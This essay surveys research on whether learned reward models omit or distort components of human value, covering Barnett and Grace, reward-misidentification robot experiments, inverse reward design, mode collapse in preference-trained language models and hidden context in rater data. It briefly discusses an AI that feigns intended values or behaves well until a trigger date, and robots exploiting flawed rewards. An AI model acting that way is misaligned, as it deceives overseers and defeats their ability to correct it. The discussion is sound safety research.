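In 2023, Matthew Barnett asked whether language models had already undermined part of the argument. His post, *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, was about the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky founded. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, seemed to follow instructions and act within moral limits fairly well, so some people thought Yudkowsky and his colleagues should have become more optimistic.

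Barnett claimed that MIRI had thought it would be hard to write down a function that reflected human values, not that MIRI had expected AI systems to misunderstand those values. He also claimed that GPT-4 came close to providing such a function. Developers could ask it to judge an outcome and use its answers as feedback when they trained another system. They would no longer need a crude proxy that obviously left out much of what people care about.

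One reader explained the idea by imagining a 100-line Python program that specifies human values perfectly. If somebody had found such a program in 2000, people should have concluded that human values aren't very complex, but they would still have had to make an AI maximise the program's output instead of something else. GPT-4 is much longer than 100 lines and far from perfect. The reader estimated that it understands human values about as well as a person at the 85th percentile.

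Barnett agreed with much of this but thought simplicity wasn't the main point. He argued that developers now had an explicit version of human values that was cheap to use, whether or not those values are simple. He also argued that this made the third claim less daunting, because an AI would need only to care about maximising a function its developers could point to.

One of his critics' replies was that MIRI's argument had always been mainly about making an AI care about human values, so a model that understands them doesn't count against it. Yudkowsky makes a similar distinction in a passage Carlsmith quotes. When a system has a false belief, its predictions fail, and reality "hits back". Nothing similar happens when a system has the wrong utility function, as long as it behaves well in training. More capable systems should therefore have more accurate beliefs about human values, but they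 won't necessarily have better values.

Another reply, about distance, was that GPT-4's judgements might be good enough for ordinary questions but not for a much stronger optimiser, which would need a more exact objective. Barnett's evidence doesn't refute this, because people had checked the model's judgements mostly on ordinary cases.

Barnett's evidence is more relevant to omission than to distance. If a model can explain why a future of endless repetition would be bad, it has learned that people dislike repetition. Developers who use its judgements are then less likely to leave out boredom than developers who write their own list of values. But the model might rate repetition as bad only when someone asks about it, and give high scores to a repetitive plan that doesn't draw attention to the problem.

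A commenter who largely agreed with Barnett thought the good news was limited. The commenter estimated that GPT-4 had dealt with about half of one of the 43 reasons Yudkowsky had listed for why advanced AI was likely to kill everyone.

### Which versions need an omission?

Only the boredom example and similar arguments for fragility depend on omitting a component of value. The other arguments depend on assumptions that someone could reject for different reasons.

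| Argument | Does it need an omission? | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| A mind lacks only boredom | Yes | Learned values that keep every component, or a future that is still good without variety |
| Nine digits of a phone number | No, a wrong digit is enough | Evidence that most parts of value can be slightly wrong without spoiling the rest |
| A mutated specification of happiness | No | Specifications that still work after small changes |
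| Extremal Goodhart | No, though an omission can cause it | A correlation that survives extreme optimisation |
| Too few bits about the true reward | No | Evidence that judgements about some outcomes carry over to many others |
| An AI knows human values but doesn't care | No | A reliable way to make a system adopt the values it has learned |

Someone could therefore accept Grace's objection to the boredom example and still expect a powerful maximiser to do great harm. They would need to believe that the learned function is badly wrong about some attainable outcome and that the optimiser will find it. Someone who shares her optimism has to believe either that learned values will stay accurate under strong optimisation or that people can correct the system before its mistakes become permanent.

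## How can a component go missing when values are learned from data?

Katja Grace is optimistic because she thinks a system trained on examples won't make the mistakes of a person writing a list. Her *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) expands a comparison with faces that she made in 2019. She thinks Yudkowsky's example shows only that value can't survive having a component "moved to zero", which she finds an odd thing to call fragility. Faces are fragile in the same sense, she argues, since leaving out the nose ruins one, but that is a mistake a child makes when drawing from memory. She looked at a website of computer-generated portraits and found that almost none of the faces were badly misshapen, although she once saw one made of neon green goo.

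She calls the distance between an AI's values and human values *d*, and asks whether it is small enough. One source of this distance is the finite number of training examples, but *d* shrinks with more data. She also challenges her opponents to describe a utility function very close to a human one that an AI might have after a lot of training and that leads to disaster. She doubts that valuing satisfaction a little too much relative to joy would do so.

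Grace makes an exception for a system that only pretends to have the values its developers want. In the 2021 podcast interview *AI's Future and Impacts with Katja Grace*, Filan raised a broader version of this problem. If developers search for a program that does well on some test, programs with many different goals might pass. One of his examples was a goal of playing nice until it is definitely 2023 and then going wild. Grace agreed that this seemed like a real problem, because a system could be far off in some respect that the selection process didn't check.

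### The most face-like image

When someone asked Nate Soares about Grace's 2022 essay, he replied, "wake me when the allegedly maximally-facelike image looks human". His point was that the website shows typical faces, while an optimiser searches for the outcome with the highest score.

The website used a generative adversarial network, which is a pair of neural networks trained against each other. The generator turns random numbers into images, and the discriminator scores images on whether they look like real photographs. A learned utility function is more like the discriminator, because it also scores things. Nobody using the website searches for the image that the discriminator scores highest.

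When researchers adjust an image to make part of an image classifier respond as strongly as possible, they usually get noise and strange repeating patterns, unless they add constraints that keep the image natural. One commenter defended Grace by finding the point where a face generator's inputs are most probable, which produced an ordinary human face. Another replied that the most probable output isn't the one with the highest score, so someone who wants an excellent essay doesn't want the most probable one.

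A third commenter thought this missed Grace's point. She was claiming that learned models don't leave out anything important, and a model can contain every part of a face even if its scores become unreliable under extreme optimisation.

Part of the disagreement comes from the difference between generating faces and classifying them. A generator has to produce the nose, or the discriminator will detect that it's missing. A classifier only has to tell faces from the other things in its training data, and since skin and eyes nearly always come with a nose in photographs, it could do well without checking for one. Reward models are more like classifiers in this respect, since they learn from people's judgements about which of two outputs is better.

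Many newer image generators are diffusion models, which start from noise and remove it in steps until a realistic image is left. Even when users steer them with a prompt, these models mostly produce images like those in their training data. They are therefore good evidence that networks can learn complicated concepts without gross omissions. They are weaker evidence about maximisation, because staying close to realistic images limits the search, much as a quantilizer limits an agent's choice of actions. An AI that produced plans this way might be fairly safe, but its plans would also tend to resemble the ones people already make.

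Mistakes are also easier to spot in faces than in values. Almost anyone can see that a face is made of green goo, and the developers can then correct the generator. It's much harder to see that a plan will do harm in twenty years. One bad face in a million does no damage, but one bad decision in a million could be a catastrophe if it were large and irreversible.

### Would richer data help?

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argued with Wentworth about this in the comments on Grace's earlier essay. Shah said that machine learning seems good at learning which things are similar. He blamed the strange mistakes of image classifiers on their data, which lets them learn concepts that predict the labels but aren't the ones people care about. He imagined a system trained on images from many more conditions, along with touch and perhaps sound, that could act on the world and observe the results.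 He expected it to learn roughly the human concept of a tree, though presumably not the concept of a Christmas tree.

Wentworth agreed about trees but didn't expect the result to carry over to values. He also wanted a way to check that a system's concepts matched human ones. He compared this to building the world's largest bridge, where no engineer would rely on earlier bridges having stayed up. Shah replied that he was predicting what would happen, not claiming that anyone could verify it. He also wasn't saying that such data would teach a system human values, because he didn't know what data would.

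The data Shah described is both larger and more varied than ordinary image data. A system that sees only photographs may not be able to tell a baseball from a picture of a baseball, but one that can also touch things can tell them apart by feel. More photographs of the same kind wouldn't help nearly as much. Similarly, Grace's *d* shrinks with more data only if the new data contains evidence about what the system has got wrong.

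### Three ways to lose a component

A learner can miss a component that people care about in at least three ways:

- **It can't express the component.** A robot that doesn't measure how close it is to people can't learn that they want it to keep its distance.
- **The component doesn't vary in the data.** If nobody in the data was ever in danger, nothing in the data shows how much they value safety.
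- **The component varies together with another one.** If expensive restaurants in the data are always quiet, a learner can't tell whether people are paying for the food or the quiet.

A component that doesn't vary leaves no sign in the data, for a simple reason. Reward models usually assume that the probability of someone preferring A to B is

1 / (1 + e^−(utility of A − utility of B)).

Suppose the learned utility is *a* + *wb*, where *w* is the weight on *b*. If *b* is 5 in every example, it adds 5*w* to the utility of both options in a comparison, A and B. The difference between their utilities doesn't depend on *w*, so every value of *w* fits the data equally well. More comparisons with *b* at 5 would not help determine *w*, however many were added.

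The final value of *w* then depends on how training works. If training changes a weight only when this improves the fit, *w* stays at its random starting value, and the learned function might even reward something people hate. Many developers also use weight decay, which pulls every weight towards zero unless the data counteracts it. With weight decay, *w* shrinks to zero and the learned function omits *b*.

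The third way is harder to notice because the component does vary in training, but only together with another component. Suppose true utility is *a* + *b*, and *b* always equals *a* in the training data. A learner that fits 2*a* ignores *b* but makes no errors on that data, and any other pair of weights that adds up to 2 fits equally well. After training, an optimiser can choose between *a* = 10, *b* = 10 and *a* = 15, *b* = 0. It picks the second option, because the learned function gives it 30 and the first only 20, but the second option's true utility is 15 and the first's is 20.

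| Learned utility | Training error | Score at (10, 10) | Score at (15, 0) | True utility of the choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 0 | 20 | 15 | 20 |
| 2a | 0 | 20 | 30 | 15 |
| 2b | 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| 3a − b | 0 | 20 | 45 | 15 |

The function 2b also omits a component, but happens to lead to the right choice here. The function 3a − b includes both components and still leads to the wrong one, because it gives *b* a negative weight.

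Weight decay would give *a* + *b* in this example, because it penalizes large weights and so splits the total equally. But this depends partly on the two signals being equally strong. If the signal for *b* were a hundred times weaker than the signal for *a*, the learner would need a much larger weight to use it. Weight decay would then give about 1.9998*a* + 0.0002*b*, which practically omits *b*. So a learner tends to rely on whichever signal is easier to use, even if people care about both.

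If *a* and *b* differ in a few examples, the data contains some evidence about *b*. But a learner can get nearly every comparison right without using that evidence, and a few mistaken labels could hide it.

The three values in Yudkowsky's thought experiments seem vulnerable in these ways, at least if a system learns only from what people do. People usually enjoy an experience less after repeating it many times, so a function that counts only enjoyment could predict most of their choices without including variety. That function would fail for a mind that could enjoy the same experience forever. People who feel they have helped a friend usually have, so their choices may not show whether they value the help or the feeling. Every person in the data is presumably conscious, so consciousness doesn't vary among them. Noses are easier to learn from pictures of faces because the pictures show them.

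But people also write about these things. A system that reads arguments about experience machines has evidence that what a person feels can differ from what is really happening, even if it has never observed a case. Language models therefore have evidence that a robot that only watches people's behaviour lacks.

### When the features can't express the component

A learner that can't express a component may still make mistakes that reveal the omission. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) present a method for detecting this problem. They point out that even a robot that tracks its uncertainty usually estimates only which of its hypotheses is correct, without checking whether any of them is.

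The method uses a common model of human behaviour, in which the probability of an action is proportional to e^(−β × cost). The cost depends on the person's goals. If β is zero, people act at random, and if it is very large, they almost always choose the best action. Most methods fix β in advance, but Bobu and colleagues estimate it together with the person's goals. If, whatever goals the robot considers, someone seems to act at random, the person may care about something that isn't on the robot's list.

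In one experiment, 12 people guided a robot arm as it carried a cup of coffee from a cupboard to a table, passing a laptop. The robot's model had three features, including the distance from the laptop but not the distance from the person. When the researchers asked people to keep the cup away from the laptop, the robot inferred the right goal with high confidence from 10 of the 12 demonstrations. When they asked people to keep the cup away from their own bodies, the robot had low confidence in every goal, which was appropriate because its model lacked that feature.

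The method worked less well when people started from a different position. Some kept the cup away from the laptop as well as from their bodies, and the robot concluded with high confidence that they were protecting the laptop. The missing component had varied with one that the robot could measure, so people's behaviour no longer looked random.

Bobu and colleagues also studied people who pushed the robot to correct it while it was moving. Here the estimate of β is

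k / (2λ × (size of the push² − size of the smallest sufficient push²)),

where *k* is the number of dimensions of the push and λ measures how much people want to avoid effort. The smallest sufficient push is the gentlest one that would have changed the robot's known features by the same amount. Suppose k/(2λ) is 1 and the squared size of someone's push is 10. If the smallest sufficient push has a squared size of 9, β is 1, and the push makes sense as an attempt to change those features. If it has a squared size of 1, β is only 0.11. The person was probably trying to do something else, such as turning the cup upright.

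They tested this with another 12 people, who corrected either the cup's height above the table or its angle. In half the tasks, the robot's model included the feature that needed correcting. When it didn't, a robot that estimated β came significantly closer to the desired behaviour than one with a fixed β, because it learned less from pushes that didn't fit its model. When the model did include the feature, there was no significant difference. Participants also reported less unintended learning when the robot estimated β.

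The robot avoids drawing the wrong conclusion, but it doesn't learn what is missing. It also can't tell whether a person cares about something else or just doesn't behave as the model predicts. Bobu and colleagues say the most serious limitation is that a more flexible model can nearly always find some explanation for what a person does. A large neural network is more likely than a three-feature robot to be able to express a given component, but less likely to show the poor fit that would reveal a missing one.

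A neural network can still miss a component of value if its inputs leave out the relevant information. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained reward models for a simulated robot that feeds a person with a spoon, using comparisons between pairs of attempts generated from a known true reward. A robot trained on the learned reward succeeded 97% of the time when the reward model's inputs included information about the food, but only 4% when they didn't. Without that information, the robot learned to bring the spoon close to the person's mouth but spilled the food.

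A robot trained on the true reward succeeded at feeding someone 99% of the time without observing the food, so information about the food was needed only to train the reward model to recognize successful feeding.

### Lava that nobody mentioned

When a component doesn't vary in the data, a system can't learn its value from that data, but it may be able to recognize that the value is uncertain. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) propose that a system should treat the reward function its designer wrote as evidence about what the designer wants, taking into account where the designer expected to use that function.

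"Inverse Reward Design" gives the example of a designer, Alice, who wants a robot to reach a target quickly while staying off the grass. She writes a reward that works well on a map of grass and dirt, but forgets that there might be lava. Her reward gives no sensible value for lava, so a robot that follows it literally may drive straight through the lava.

Inverse reward design assumes that designers usually choose rewards that lead to good behaviour in the training environment. The probability that Alice would write a particular reward is proportional to

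e^(β × true reward earned in training),

where β measures how good she is at designing rewards. On a map without lava, her reward leads to the same behaviour whether she hates lava, likes it or doesn't care. The robot should therefore conclude that her reward says nothing about how she feels about lava.

This uncertainty alone doesn't make the robot careful. Suppose a route through one square of lava takes 6 steps, a route around it takes 10, and each step loses 1 point. The robot assigns equal probability to the lava being worth −20, 0 or +20. The short route then scores −26, −6 or +14, an average of −6, compared with −10 for the long route. A robot that maximises the average takes the short route, as it would if it were certain the lava was harmless. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot choose the route with the best worst case. It takes the long route, because −10 is better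 than −26.

They tested this on simulated maps. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava. Robots that used inverse reward design entered the lava less often than robots that took the reward literally. In a harder version, the robot had no label for lava, only 50 numbers describing each square. It still mostly avoided lava when Alice's reward used those numbers directly. Both kinds of robot did worse when her reward used a classifier that sorted every square into dirt, grass or target. The literal robot did worse because the classifier could mistake lava for the target. The robot that used inverse reward design had to infer what Alice might want from behaviour planned on squares the classifier had already sorted, which made it harder to work out what her reward left uncertain.

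Another experiment involved components that vary together. The robot had two sensors that always agreed in training. On the test map, one sensor read some squares as the target while the other read them as grass. A robot that took the reward literally could go to these squares if it relied on the wrong sensor. The cautious robot allowed for the fact that Alice might have meant either sensor, so it went to a target on which both agreed.

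*Inverse Reward Design* can therefore help with both problems, but only if the system can express the missing component. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a robot that sees terrain only as amounts of red, green and blue. The reward functions it considers are weighted sums of these amounts, and probably none of them matches what Alice wants. The robot could be uncertain about all of these reward functions and still not consider the right one.

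*Risk Averse Bayesian Reward Learning for Autonomous Navigation from Human Demonstration* (2021) describes a simulated robot that learns from a person driving it. The person drove it only in an area without mud, so the demonstrations contained no evidence about how to treat mud. Gaps like this are common. For example, heavy rain can change the ground after developers have collected their data.

### High accuracy and the wrong goal

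Tien and colleagues show that a reward model can do well on a test and still learn the wrong goal. They studied three simulated tasks in which a robot arm had to reach a target, feed a person or scratch an itch. They trained each reward model on 52,326 comparisons and gave it all the information needed to work out the true reward. They then trained one robot on the learned reward and another on the true one.

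| Task | Accuracy on new comparisons | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In all three tasks, the learned reward scored the unsuccessful robot higher than the successful one, so the robots hadn't simply failed to find good behaviour.

In the reaching task, faster movement was slightly correlated with higher true reward in the training data. The reward model gave speed a small positive weight, and the robot learned to fold its arm and spin very fast. In the feeding task, nearly every attempt brought the spoon towards the mouth from the front. The model learned to reward moving the spoon further in that direction instead of getting it close to the mouth, so the robot moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head.

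The first reward model added something that people didn't care about, and the second used the right measurement in the wrong way, so neither mistake is strictly an omission. Both arose because two things were correlated in training, as *a* and *b* are in the example above. So high accuracy on new comparisons doesn't rule out this kind of problem if they come from the same source as the old ones.

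A network may also fail to learn a component that it could in principle express, if the component depends on many measurements in a complicated way. In the scratching task, the robot had to touch the right place, move far enough between touches and not press too hard. The reward model had all the measurements it needed, but it didn't learn what counted as scratching, even with more data, a larger network, no irrelevant inputs and perfectly accurate comparisons. The robot did much better once the researchers added an input that directly recorded whether it had scratched.

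Tien and colleagues also added mistakes and other kinds of noise to the comparisons. In some cases the robots behaved far worse even though the reward models were no less accurate on test comparisons. EPIC distance was also misleading. The models trained on noisy comparisons looked closer to the true reward than the model trained on perfect ones when the distance was measured on the training data, but they were further away when it was measured on the situations that the trained robots reached.

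*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) studies the same kind of mistake in systems that learn from a fixed set of comparisons. It also describes a related problem in CoinRun, a video game in which the player collects a coin. The coin was always on the right during training, and some agents learned to run right instead of going to the coin. The reward was correct, which shows that an agent can fail to learn a component of value even if its reward function includes it.

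These experiments used small networks or short lists of features, mostly in simulation, and the true goals were simple enough for researchers to write down, so the results don't show how often a modern model trained on vast amounts of text would make the same mistakes. But the mistakes can happen even with plenty of data and careful testing, so Grace's argument holds only if the data is varied as well as plentiful.

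### How should a cautious agent act?

An agent that knows it might be missing something can do better than one that settles on a single function that fits the data. In the example where *a* and *b* are always equal, suppose the agent considers all non-negative weights on *a* and *b* that add up to 2 equally likely. Each weight then averages 1. If the agent can choose between *a* = 25, *b* = −100 and *a* = 10, *b* = 10, the first outcome has an average score of −75 and the second has 20, so it chooses the second. An agent that had settled on 2*a* would score them 50 and 20 and choose the first.

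Averaging works here because the data shows that the two weights add up to 2. It doesn't help with lava, because the data contains no information about it and the average depends entirely on the agent's prior assumptions. An agent that expects unfamiliar things to be harmful will avoid them, but one that considers harm and benefit equally likely won't.

Planning for the worst case protects against both problems, but it also leads an agent to reject good options. If the choice is between a = 10, b = 10 and a = 25, b = 0, the second option is better, with a true utility of 25. A worst-case agent rejects it because it would be worth nothing if people cared only about *b*. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a robot that avoids lava because it plans for the worst case would also avoid a giant pot of gold.

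Worst-case planning also depends on the baseline the agent compares its options with. If staying put scores zero under every possible reward, the agent will move only when moving is better than staying under all of them. With enough uncertainty, it may never move. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried several baselines and got the best results with the robot's average behaviour in training, which led the robot to prefer routes like those that had worked before.

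Another way to be cautious is to penalise an agent for leaving familiar situations. Tien and colleagues tried such a penalty, using a second network to estimate how far the robot had moved from the training data. The robot performed even worse, because it learned to exploit errors in the penalty as well. Tien and colleagues thought other versions of the penalty might still work.

Asking people is often better than guessing. In the example with *a* and *b*, the agent could ask whether someone would prefer (15, 0) or (10, 10). A person whose true utility is a + b would choose (10, 10), which rules out every function with a weight above 1.33 on *a*, including 2a. No amount of the original data could have ruled these functions out, but the question can because it includes an option where *a* and *b* differ.

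But to ask that question, the agent must already represent *b* and suspect that it matters. If *b* isn't among its features, the agent could show people complete descriptions of possible outcomes and let them notice what is wrong. This works only if the descriptions include *b* and people recognise its importance when they see it. People asked about a future of endless repetition might object immediately, but might not if shown only one excellent day from it.

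## What do the reward models and values of current language models leave out?

People who help train language models usually compare two answers to the same prompt, and never see the thousands of other answers the model will give to that prompt.

Developers fit a reward model to many of these comparisons, then train the language model to score highly on it, with the usual penalty for moving away from its original behaviour. The objective is

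average reward − β × KL,

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original model and β is the strength of the penalty. At the best compromise, shifting a little probability from one answer to another can't improve the total. That holds only if

reward − β × log(new probability / starting probability)

is the same for every answer. Rearranging this, as *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) does in full, makes the new probability of each answer proportional to

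starting probability × e^(reward/β).

Cross and colleagues study the same process, with the power k equal to 1/β.

### Scoring one answer at a time

Suppose people like answers A and B equally, but would rather the model gave each of them half the time than the same one every time. A model that always gives one answer gets that answer's score, while a model that gives each half the time gets the average of the two. An average can't be higher than both scores, so no choice of scores can make the mixture do better than always giving a top-scoring answer. This is an omission in the strict sense, because the reward can't depend on variety across answers, whatever comparisons people provide.

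The penalty partly protects variety, though indirectly, by keeping the model close to its original, more varied behaviour. Suppose A scores 1.00, B scores 0.95, and the two start out equally likely. After training, the odds in favour of A are e^(0.05/β).

| Penalty strength β | Odds of A to B | Chance that two people get different answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 0.05 | 2.7 to 1 | 39% |
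| 0.01 | 148 to 1 | 1.3% |

With the weaker penalty, a difference most people would hardly notice almost eliminates B. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) conclude that even an algorithm that solved the problem perfectly would produce this loss of variety, so the loss isn't a fault in the training algorithm.

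They also point out that when two answers have the same score, training leaves their relative probabilities unchanged. An excellent answer that starts out 100 times rarer than another with the same score stays 100 times rarer, however weak the penalty.

Researchers call this narrowing "mode collapse", a term that can overstate how complete it is. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that, under a penalty of this kind, every answer the original model could give keeps some probability. But that probability can be so small that nobody ever sees the answer.

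A model that always gives the best answer isn't necessarily doing anything wrong, because people who ask for the boiling point of water don't want variety. Variety matters more when they ask for a story, a business idea or an opinion on a contested question.

The result resembles Yudkowsky's first mind, which fills a whole future with one experience, but only by analogy. A language model gives the same answer to many people, most of whom see it once. Someone who wants a single metaphor for a wedding speech loses nothing if a stranger gets the same one.

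### Raters who like the familiar

People also tend to prefer text that is familiar and easy to predict. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias and argue that it is a major cause of lost variety. They tested for it in HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with the same correctness rating. They then used a base model, which is a language model before developers train it to be an assistant, to measure how probable each answer was. People tended to rate the more probable answers as more helpful.

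Zhang and colleagues write the reward as

true reward + α × log(starting probability),

where α measures the bias. They estimated α at 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. If you put this reward into the formula for the trained model, the new probability is proportional to

(starting probability)^(1 + α/β) × e^(true reward/β).

Suppose two answers are equally good, but one starts out twice as likely as the other. Without the bias, the odds stay at 2 to 1. If α equals β, they rise to 4 to 1, and if α is five times β, they rise to 64 to 1. The error here is an extra component in the reward model, which gives weight to familiarity as well as quality.

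It is hard to tell how much of this preference is a bias. Predictable text may be clearer, which a correctness rating wouldn't capture. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) notes that improbable text is often defective, and that making a model's word choices more random tends to produce incoherence more than novelty.

*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) points out that if raters like familiar text, a reward model that predicts their ratings perfectly will also reward familiar text. More comparisons of this kind wouldn't remove that bias, because they would only teach the model the raters' taste more exactly. That taste may be a poor guide to what raters would want from a thousand answers, even if it is a fair guide to which single answer they like best.

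### How similar are the answers?

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) measured how repetitive language models' answers are. They took 100 open-ended prompts that people had given to chatbots and collected 50 answers to each from each of 25 models. They then used another model to represent each answer's meaning as a list of numbers and calculated how similar the lists were, with 1 as the maximum. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to the same prompt had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers to unrelated prompts scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

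Different models also gave similar answers, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. Two versions of the Qwen model wrote an identical motto for a self-help page. When Jiang and colleagues asked for a metaphor about time, most answers compared time to a river, and a smaller group compared it to a weaver.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that unrelated prompts are too easy a comparison. Any two answers to the same prompt share a topic and usually a length and tone, so they look similar even if their ideas differ. The researchers examined pairs of answers from the original study that responded to the same prompt with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The typical similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of the pairs were above 0.8, depending on how the researchers identified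 different ideas. Jiang and colleagues had reported that 61% of all same-prompt pairs were above 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. So some convergence remains, but it is smaller than the original comparison suggests.

Neither team measured how much people's answers vary. In Schaeffer and colleagues' test of 15 newer models, 80.5% of 750 metaphors about time involved a river, but people have compared time to a river since antiquity and might do so nearly as often as the models did. The researchers tried to collect human answers on a small scale, but suspected that language models had written most of them.

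### Where does the variety go?

Finding out whether preference training is responsible requires comparing the same model before and after each stage of training. Zhang and colleagues made this comparison in *Verbalized Sampling*, using poems written by Tulu 3, a model family with published intermediate versions. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) made it for Olmo 3 on 15 tasks, including summaries, mathematics, code and stories. Olmo 3 comes in a Think version, which writes out its reasoning before answering, and an Instruct version, which answers directly.

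Both families first learn to imitate example answers, then learn directly from preference comparisons, without a separate reward model. The table shows how much of the base model's variety remained, measured by how much the answers differed in meaning.

| Model | After imitation | After preference training |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 Think, 15 tasks | 38% | 34% |
| Olmo 3 Instruct, 15 tasks | 62% | 39% |
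| Tulu 3, poems | 46% | 24% |

Imitation removed more variety than preference training in all three cases. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the especially large drop in the Think version to its examples, which came from only two other models. The Instruct version started from the Think version's imitation stage, then learned from a broader set of sources and regained some of the variety. Six models that skipped both stages and went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning kept 93% of the variety on average.

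Other results conflict with this. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) describes a study by Liu in which imitation preserved variety and preference training reduced it. After training, for between 40% and 79% of the questions in one test, all the answers meant the same thing. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reports that imitation can also make a model's output more varied than the data it is supposed to match. The outcome seems to depend on the model and the examples, so scoring one answer at a time explains only part of the loss of variety.

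Some of the lost variety was also worthless, because a model that makes fewer mistakes gives fewer different answers. To exclude this effect, Karouzos and colleagues looked only at correct answers. On a test of following instructions, 83% of the drop in variety remained, compared with only 38% on a set of programming problems.

The stories show that comparing single answers can hide a loss of variety. The variety of Olmo 3's stories fell by about 63%, yet a language model acting as judge preferred the trained versions' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. The judge may have been right about nearly every pair. Such comparisons miss the kind of repetition that Zhang and colleagues found when they asked a model for a story that begins "Without a goodbye". In all three of the stories they print, a woman called Elara vanishes and leaves her side of the bed cold.

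### Getting variety back

One remedy, described in *Verbalized Sampling*, is to ask the model for several answers at once and the probability of each. If the user asks for five jokes, the whole list is a single answer, and a typical list contains five different jokes. Across poems, stories and jokes, this method gave 1.6 to 2.1 times as much variety as asking for one answer at a time. After preference training, Tulu 3's poems kept about two-thirds of the base model's variety with this method, compared with 24% with ordinary prompts.

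People also rated the jokes as more varied with the new method. On a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar), pairs of jokes scored 1.83 with ordinary prompts and 3.01 with the new method. But a plain request for five jokes, without probabilities, scored 2.93, so most of the gain came from asking for a list. The probabilities mattered more for poems.

Schaeffer and colleagues tried rewording the prompt, such as by telling the model it was a poet known for startling imagery. Among answers with a clear central idea, the most common idea's share fell from 48% to about 35% with the most effective wordings. Answers without a clear central idea became about twice as common. The effective number of different ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could have been due to chance.

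Karouzos and colleagues conclude that changes after training can't solve the problem by themselves. They tested stopping the Think models from writing out their reasoning, which restored little or no variety, but this doesn't rule out better prompts. Some prompts do restore variety, which suggests that much of it is still in the model, although the user has to ask for it.

Developers could also change the reward. GX-Chen and colleagues raise the scores of good answers that started out rare. With β at 0.05, if one of two equally good answers starts out ten times as likely as the other, the rarer one needs a bonus of 0.05 × log 10, or about 0.115, to become equally likely. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes dividing each outcome's reward by its current probability, so that more frequent outcomes have their rewards reduced more. Without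 a penalty, this makes probabilities proportional to rewards, so two answers that score 1.00 and 0.95 come up 51% and 49% of the time.

Both methods add variety, or something close to it, to the objective. The researchers could do this only because they already knew it was missing, so nobody can use the same approach to add a component that has gone unnoticed.

### What a pooled score hides

A reward model can also miss something because its training data doesn't record who made each judgement, or why. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call such information hidden context. In their example, a company uses comparisons from its customers to train a chatbot that advises American students on applying to college. Most customers have high incomes and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college.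 The chatbot learns to mention the grants less, which slightly helps the majority but seriously harms students who need the money.

Suppose 80% of customers have high incomes and lose 1 point of utility from an answer that mentions the grants, while the other 20% gain 10 points. On average, mentioning them is better by

0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 points.

But 80% of the comparisons favour the answer without the grants. Under the usual formula for people's choices, the reward model scores that answer higher by log(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39. The difference would be the same even if the grants were worth 1,000 points to the students who need them, because each comparison records which answer someone prefers, not how strongly.

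Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when there are more than two possible answers, a reward model trained in the standard way ranks them by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by the probability that people prefer it to another answer chosen at random. They also prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from comparisons between answers, even with unlimited data.

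The two rankings agree if the hidden context adds the same kind of random noise to every answer's utility. When they disagree, average utility isn't always the better guide, since it can give a few people with extreme preferences too much influence.

In the grant example, the learned utility omits income but still gives some weight to the needs of poorer students. That weight is their share of the votes, one fifth, however much is at stake for them. A reward model given each customer's income could learn that the best answer depends on who is asking.

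Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the idea on a set of comparisons from Anthropic. People were instructed to choose the more helpful and honest answer in half of the comparisons and the less harmful answer in the other half. The data given to the reward model doesn't show which instruction they were following. The researchers then scored pairs of safe and harmful answers to "jailbreaks", which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers.

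| Reward model trained on | Prefers the harmful answer to a jailbreak | Agrees with people about helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness comparisons | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness comparisons | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

A reward model trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons was about seven times as likely to favour a harmful answer as one trained on harmlessness comparisons alone. But the model trained only on harmlessness was no better than chance at judging helpfulness, so leaving out the helpfulness data wasn't a solution.

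To remedy this, they have the reward model predict a range of possible scores for each answer. A wide range suggests that people judged similar answers by different standards. In one version, differences between the answers explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% when the two were combined. Developers can be cautious by using a score near the bottom of each range. In another version, this reduced the share of jailbreaks on which the harmful answer got the higher score from 32.1% to 13.4%, with no loss of accuracy in judging helpfulness.

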